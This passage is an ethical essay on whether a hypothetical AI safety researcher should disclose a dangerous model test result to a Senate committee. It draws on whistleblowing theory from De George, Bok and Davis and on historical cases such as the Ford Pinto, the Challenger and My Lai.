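Her colleagues' trust deserves more weight. People on a safety team need to share awkward and half-formed thoughts with each other, and they will share fewer if they think a colleague might pass them on to the Senate. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes a similar conflict. A technology company employee, while reviewing a paper for an academic conference, learns in confidence about a flaw that puts millions of the company's users at risk. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would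 tell the company, because the harm to users is much greater than the harm to the paper's authors' careers. But someone who starts from duties must also consider the authors' autonomy and the reviewer's promise to keep peer review confidential. Those authors had done nothing wrong, so if Dana's managers are ignoring a danger, they have a weaker claim to her silence than the authors had to the reviewer's.

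The best reason for Dana to stay silent is the harm a leak could do, but that harm depends on what she sends. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that letting outside reviewers into AI companies risks the theft of a model's weights, or of unwritten knowledge about how to develop one, which could threaten national security. They also cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A Senate office is also a third party, and probably less secure than an AI developer, but Dana can leave anything that would help a thief out of her summary.

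### When a danger is serious enough

According to *Confidentiality and its limits*, professionals may break confidence when a threat to health or safety is major, credible, clear and imminent, even if nobody has committed a crime. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the police, who questioned the patient and released him. He later murdered her. California's Supreme Court eventually held that therapists have a duty to protect their patients' intended victims.

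Dana can't identify a particular victim. Suppose the test suggests that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The harm would be major, but the threat might not be clear, because a lab result doesn't prove that a stranger could repeat it with the product's safeguards on. If there is a 1% chance that the model will help someone kill 10,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths, which surely justifies breaking a promise. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths, and she should probably keep the promise. Dana doesn't know which estimate is closer to the truth. She would learn more about that by repeating the test, or by asking a biologist on her team to review it, than by thinking harder about ethics.

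Whether the danger is legal matters less. When legislators have studied a risk and decided to allow it, an employee who breaks confidence to fight it is partly substituting her judgement for theirs. But they have made no decision about a danger they have never heard of. The law also covers some obvious misconduct poorly. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any existing law, though California has since partly closed that gap.

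### De George and the Ford Pinto

Richard De George, a business ethicist, drew up the best-known conditions for whistleblowing while writing about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Like Dana's model, the Pinto was at first dangerous but legal, since no federal standard for fuel leaks in such collisions applied to it before the 1977 model year. The danger was also debatable, because Ford's engineers knew about the flaw but calculated that the Pinto was no less safe than other American cars of its size.

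Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes De George's rule of thumb. Engineers may go public if the product will do serious harm, they have told their superiors, and they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and there is strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

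De George writes of "the harm that will be done by the product", but Dana knows only that harm might be done. Applied strictly, this condition would keep most AI safety researchers quiet until it was too late, so it makes more sense to ask how serious the risk is. The requirement to take a concern as far as the board also suits cars better than AI models, because a car takes years to design and an AI company could release Dana's model within weeks. Her concern could reach the directors through California's anonymous channel, but they might receive it only once a quarter. She should try to reach the board if there is time, but she should not feel bound to wait if there isn't.

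De George's account probably gives Dana no duty to speak, since nobody who writes to Congress has strong evidence that Congress will act. His demand for documented evidence also pushes employees towards copying files. It should be enough for Dana to know that the files exist, because a committee can subpoena them. De George was writing about telling the whole public. A confidential message to a few Senate staff does the company much less damage, so it should require somewhat less justification.

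### Bok on loyalty and accuracy

Bok (1980), in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within the organisation they work for. She thinks they do three things at once, each with its own obligation. They dissent, so they must get their facts right. They breach loyalty to their colleagues, so they should first look for a way to avoid the breach. And they accuse particular people, so they must be fair to those people and honest about their own motives.

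Bok also thinks a whistleblower needs a concrete risk to report, not just a gloomy prediction. Dana has one, but she could easily undermine her report by overstating it. She can report, as a fact that someone can check, that the model correctly answered 14 of 20 questions about culturing a pathogen with its safeguards off. Saying that the model can build a bioweapon would be an inference, and probably a bad one. Her summary should keep facts and inferences separate and include the result that most favours the company.

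Whistleblowers often have mixed motives. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least 26 had a moral motive and at least 10 had a grudge, so at least six had both. A grudge does not make a test result false, but Dana should ask herself whether she would send the same email about a manager she liked.

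Ronald Duska, another business ethicist, would drop the concern about loyalty because he holds that no one can owe loyalty to a company, according to Oxford University Press's summary of his argument. He may well be right about companies, but Dana can still owe loyalty to her colleagues, some of whom have trusted her. She can respect that trust by describing the company's decisions and leaving out who said what in meetings, unless the committee needs to know.

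### Davis on complicity

In January 1986 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued that it was too cold to launch the Challenger safely. His managers overruled him, and the shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board. Boisjoly then told a presidential commission what had happened. Most people think he was right to testify, but his testimony came too late to prevent the disaster.

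*Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (Davis, 1996) uses this case against the standard theory, which justifies whistleblowing by the harm it prevents. Davis thinks an employee must speak to avoid complicity in a wrong. Roughly, she has a duty to reveal what she has learned through her work if her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. She must be justified in believing this, and it must be true. She may tell the public or a suitable representative of it, and a legislator seems about as suitable as anyone. Defenders of the standard theory can answer that Boisjoly's testimony might have prevented the next accident.

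Davis's theory handles an uncertain danger better than De George's in one respect. Exposing people to a serious risk without their consent can be wrong even if, by luck, nobody gets hurt. If Dana's employer releases the model and tells customers that its safety team has tested it, the company is using her work to reassure them. Unless she objected, she would be helping to mislead them, whether or not a disaster followed.

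But the theory makes her duty depend on facts she cannot check. If she believes on good evidence that the release is seriously wrong, but the safeguards later turn out to have been adequate, she never had the duty. Oddly, the theory also implies that an accountant at the same company who came across the test result would have no duty to report it, because his work contributed nothing to the wrong, even though he could warn the Senate just as well as Dana could. Beri and Baker counted between 20% and 33% of their whistleblowers as complicit, so complicity explains only some of the cases people admire. It is better to treat complicity as an extra reason to speak than as the only one.

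### Whether she has a duty to speak

Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether whistleblowing is supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires, because whistleblowers so often suffer for it. In Beri and Baker's sample of famous cases, 57% to 67% of whistleblowers faced retaliation from employers or others, and about half suffered damage to their careers. These figures may not be typical, but Dana has a great deal to lose.

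Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, distinguish between whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience and as an ordinary part of a job, through which an organisation corrects its own mistakes. In their book *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, they argue that an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty, while reporting within a system of public accountability can be one. Jing (2024), in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, objects that such a system works only in organisations that are already fairly open, and that in a secretive one somebody still has to act alone.

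The distinction is still useful in Dana's case. She plainly has a duty to report the result to her managers, because that is part of what the company pays her to do. Writing to the Senate is outside her job, and her reasons for doing it are those of a citizen who happens to know something important.

She may have further duties as a member of her profession. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computer scientists, tells its members to report signs of risk in a system. If leaders do not act, its code states, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'" (quoted in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, 2018). The ACM also warns that misguided reports can do harm. It tells members to keep confidences unless the information is evidence that someone has broken the law, their organisation's rules or the code itself, and then to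 tell only the appropriate authorities. This exception would cover a company that ignored its own safety policy. However, "may be necessary" is much weaker than "must", and the ACM cannot revoke a programmer's licence, because programmers do not need one to work.

How much we blame an employee for keeping quiet should depend partly on what she would lose by speaking. If she would lose her shares and her career, we can admire her for speaking but can hardly blame her for staying silent. If the law protected her job and equity, she would have less of an excuse. Better whistleblower laws would therefore make silence harder to defend, as well as making disclosure safer.

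### What a legislature can do that others cannot

Boot lists three places to take a report: the organisation itself, the proper supervisory authorities, and the public. A legislature falls between the last two because it can hear a report in private, as a regulator can, but can also decide, as the public can, that the rules themselves are wrong.

Legislators also have a better claim than the company to decide how much risk is acceptable. If Dana's employer releases the model, it will expose millions of people to risk, and those people vote for senators but not for the company's board. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) argues that disclosing state secrets can be justified if the disclosure is suitably constrained and reveals something the public ought to know and deliberate about. A private company's secrets usually deserve less protection than a state's, and a committee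 can begin that deliberation without publishing everything at once.

Legislators do sometimes get results. After American soldiers massacred more than 500 civilians at My Lai in March 1968, the army reported a successful battle. A year later, Ronald Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about the killings from men who were there, wrote to members of Congress and other officials. He had no documents and had not witnessed the killings. Several members demanded action, and the army charged Lieutenant William Calley with murder. In a much smaller case, described by the University of Galway, a whistleblower at NHS Highland, a Scottish health board, went to her member of the Scottish Parliament, who played an important part in resolving her case. But politicians have much more direct influence over armies and public hospitals than over a private company.

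### Why a committee may be a bad choice

A committee member may want Dana's evidence mainly to attack the other party or a company he dislikes. A member of the minority may have little use for it except publicity. A legislator may also turn against the person who objected. After the My Lai massacre, Mendel Rivers, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that the one soldier who deserved punishment was Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who had tried to stop the killing. Dana could reduce these risks by approaching senior staff from both parties together, but that would also double the number of people who might leak the evidence.

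Committees leak, and they sometimes publish things deliberately, as the Meta researchers found. A leak of the general finding might do little harm, but if the method leaked, the result could be disastrous and Dana could not undo it.

Few legislators could judge the test for themselves. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on such matters until Congress stopped funding it in 1995, and the Government Accountability Office now does some of the same work. A senator might easily announce that a chatbot teaches people to make weapons when the dangerous answers came from an internal version that the public cannot use. An employee can guard against this by describing the test conditions in the first few lines of the disclosure and offering to explain the test to an expert the committee trusts.

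Congress is also slow, which causes a problem for the rule that a danger must be imminent before anyone breaks confidence. If the company will release the model on Friday, the Senate can't pass a law by then, and the people who could stop the release are Dana's managers, the board and perhaps a government agency. A legislature is more useful for a danger that will grow over several years. Dana therefore shouldn't have to show that disaster is close before she writes to a committee, only that waiting would waste time the committee needs.

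On balance, it is better to tell a regulator than a legislator if the company has broken a law that the regulator enforces. If the company is doing something dangerous but legal, a legislative committee is usually the best outsider to tell. A committee is better than a newspaper, at least at first, because it can keep a mistaken warning private.

### She might be wrong

Jing discusses a theory that justifies whistleblowing as freedom of conscience, and objects that power shapes people's consciences. Blake Lemoine's case suggests a simpler objection, that an employee's sincerity is not evidence that he is right about a machine. Lemoine was sincere, but nearly every expert thought he was mistaken.

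The problem is worse when many people have the same information. Suppose 20 employees see a harmless result, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that the Senate must hear about it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them will tell the Senate is about 64%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The most alarmed person acts for everyone, and that person is quite likely to be mistaken.

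Dana should therefore find out what her colleagues think and why. If several of them have examined the result and can explain why it is harmless, she should probably drop the matter. Their silence would be much weaker evidence, because people who agree with her may be keeping quiet out of fear of retaliation or because of social pressure. Fear of retaliation helped discourage people from reporting in at least 43% of Beri and Baker's cases, and social pressure did in at least 47%.

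She doesn't have to be certain, though. People may die if she is right and says nothing, whereas a mistaken warning sent only to a committee will waste a few hours of staff time and make the company answer some questions. She is therefore justified in giving a confidential warning on weaker evidence than a public one would need. She still needs some evidence, because a committee that receives many false alarms will stop reading warnings.

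### Companies might stop looking for dangers

If any alarming test result can end up in the Senate, a company has a reason to run fewer tests, write less down, show results to fewer people, or avoid hiring people who worry about them. This is a serious objection because much safety testing is still voluntary, and a company can prevent a leak by not running the test.

Some evidence supports the opposite view. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* argues that when organisations punish or discourage internal reports, bad practices typically get worse until somebody feels compelled to go to the press or the government. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees among the risks of outside reviews, but they also cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they had kept from senior management. Nobody seems to have measured which effect would be larger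 at an AI developer.

The objection is much weaker if employees report only dangers that the company has failed to deal with, which is the line the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would draw. If the company fixes the problem, Dana should not tell the committee, however frightening the result was.

### She could resign instead

Resigning would do nothing for the people at risk, though it might seem the honest course if Dana can no longer keep her side of an agreement whose terms and money she accepted. It would end her own part in the company's work, which matters on Davis's theory. But she would still be bound by the confidentiality agreement, as Daniel Kokotajlo was after he left OpenAI, and the company would have one fewer person willing to object.

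The people at risk never signed a confidentiality agreement, and Dana and her employer cannot bargain away those people's interest in being warned. They have almost no way of getting a warning except from an insider like Dana. Katyal argues that whistleblowing deserves more attention in AI because the systems are hard for outsiders to understand and trade secrecy can keep outsiders from examining them. If everyone who sees a danger resigns quietly, the public does not learn about it.

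The objection still has some merit. Giving a single warning about a particular danger is different from staying on for years as the committee's secret source. An employee who no longer intends to keep confidences in general should stop accepting them from her colleagues.

### What to send, and in what order

Dana should normally write to her manager first, saying what the test found, what she thinks the company should do and by when. Bocchiola and Ceva, in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, argue that an institution's own members should be the first to oversee it. People inside the company can also act fastest, and they may know something she doesn't. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample reported internally first, but at least 83% ended up going to an outsider. The sample probably understates how often internal reporting works, because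 someone whose manager fixes the problem rarely becomes a famous whistleblower. Dana may skip this step in much the same cases as New York's law allows, such as when she has good reason to think that the company would destroy the evidence.

Next, she should see her own lawyer, who can hear the whole story in confidence and tell her what she risks. She may also need someone calm to talk to. Beri and Baker had the impression that many of their whistleblowers were too distressed to decide well, and they cite a study of 26 drug industry whistleblowers in which half reported stress-related health problems. They suggest that a future AI whistleblower office could include an advice service. Until one exists, a lawyer can at least get her to wait a day before she sends anything.

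Dana can then disclose the information in stages. Homewood and colleagues describe a similar scale for publishing the results of a compliance review, from acknowledging only that it took place to publishing a detailed report, with different readers receiving different amounts of detail. Dana could first tell committee staff that a test revealed a serious danger and that the company has not responded adequately. If they are interested, she could send a summary of what the model did and under what conditions. She should withhold the full report unless it is subpoenaed, and nobody on the committee needs the prompts that produced the dangerous answers.

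A closed session is the right place for details that could help an attacker. It also lets members ask Dana questions, so she can correct a misunderstanding before it reaches the news. But secrecy can protect a committee that does nothing. The public learned of the My Lai massacre only when the press reported it in November 1969, months after Congress had heard about it. Dana could reasonably ask the committee to publish the general finding once the hazardous details have been removed.

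If the committee ignores her, the case for telling the public becomes stronger. "Right to Warn" makes a similar argument about failed internal processes. She should first check whether the staff understood her, and perhaps try another committee. If she does speak publicly, she should say that the company has found a serious danger and is not dealing with it, but give the report itself only to someone with the authority to demand it.
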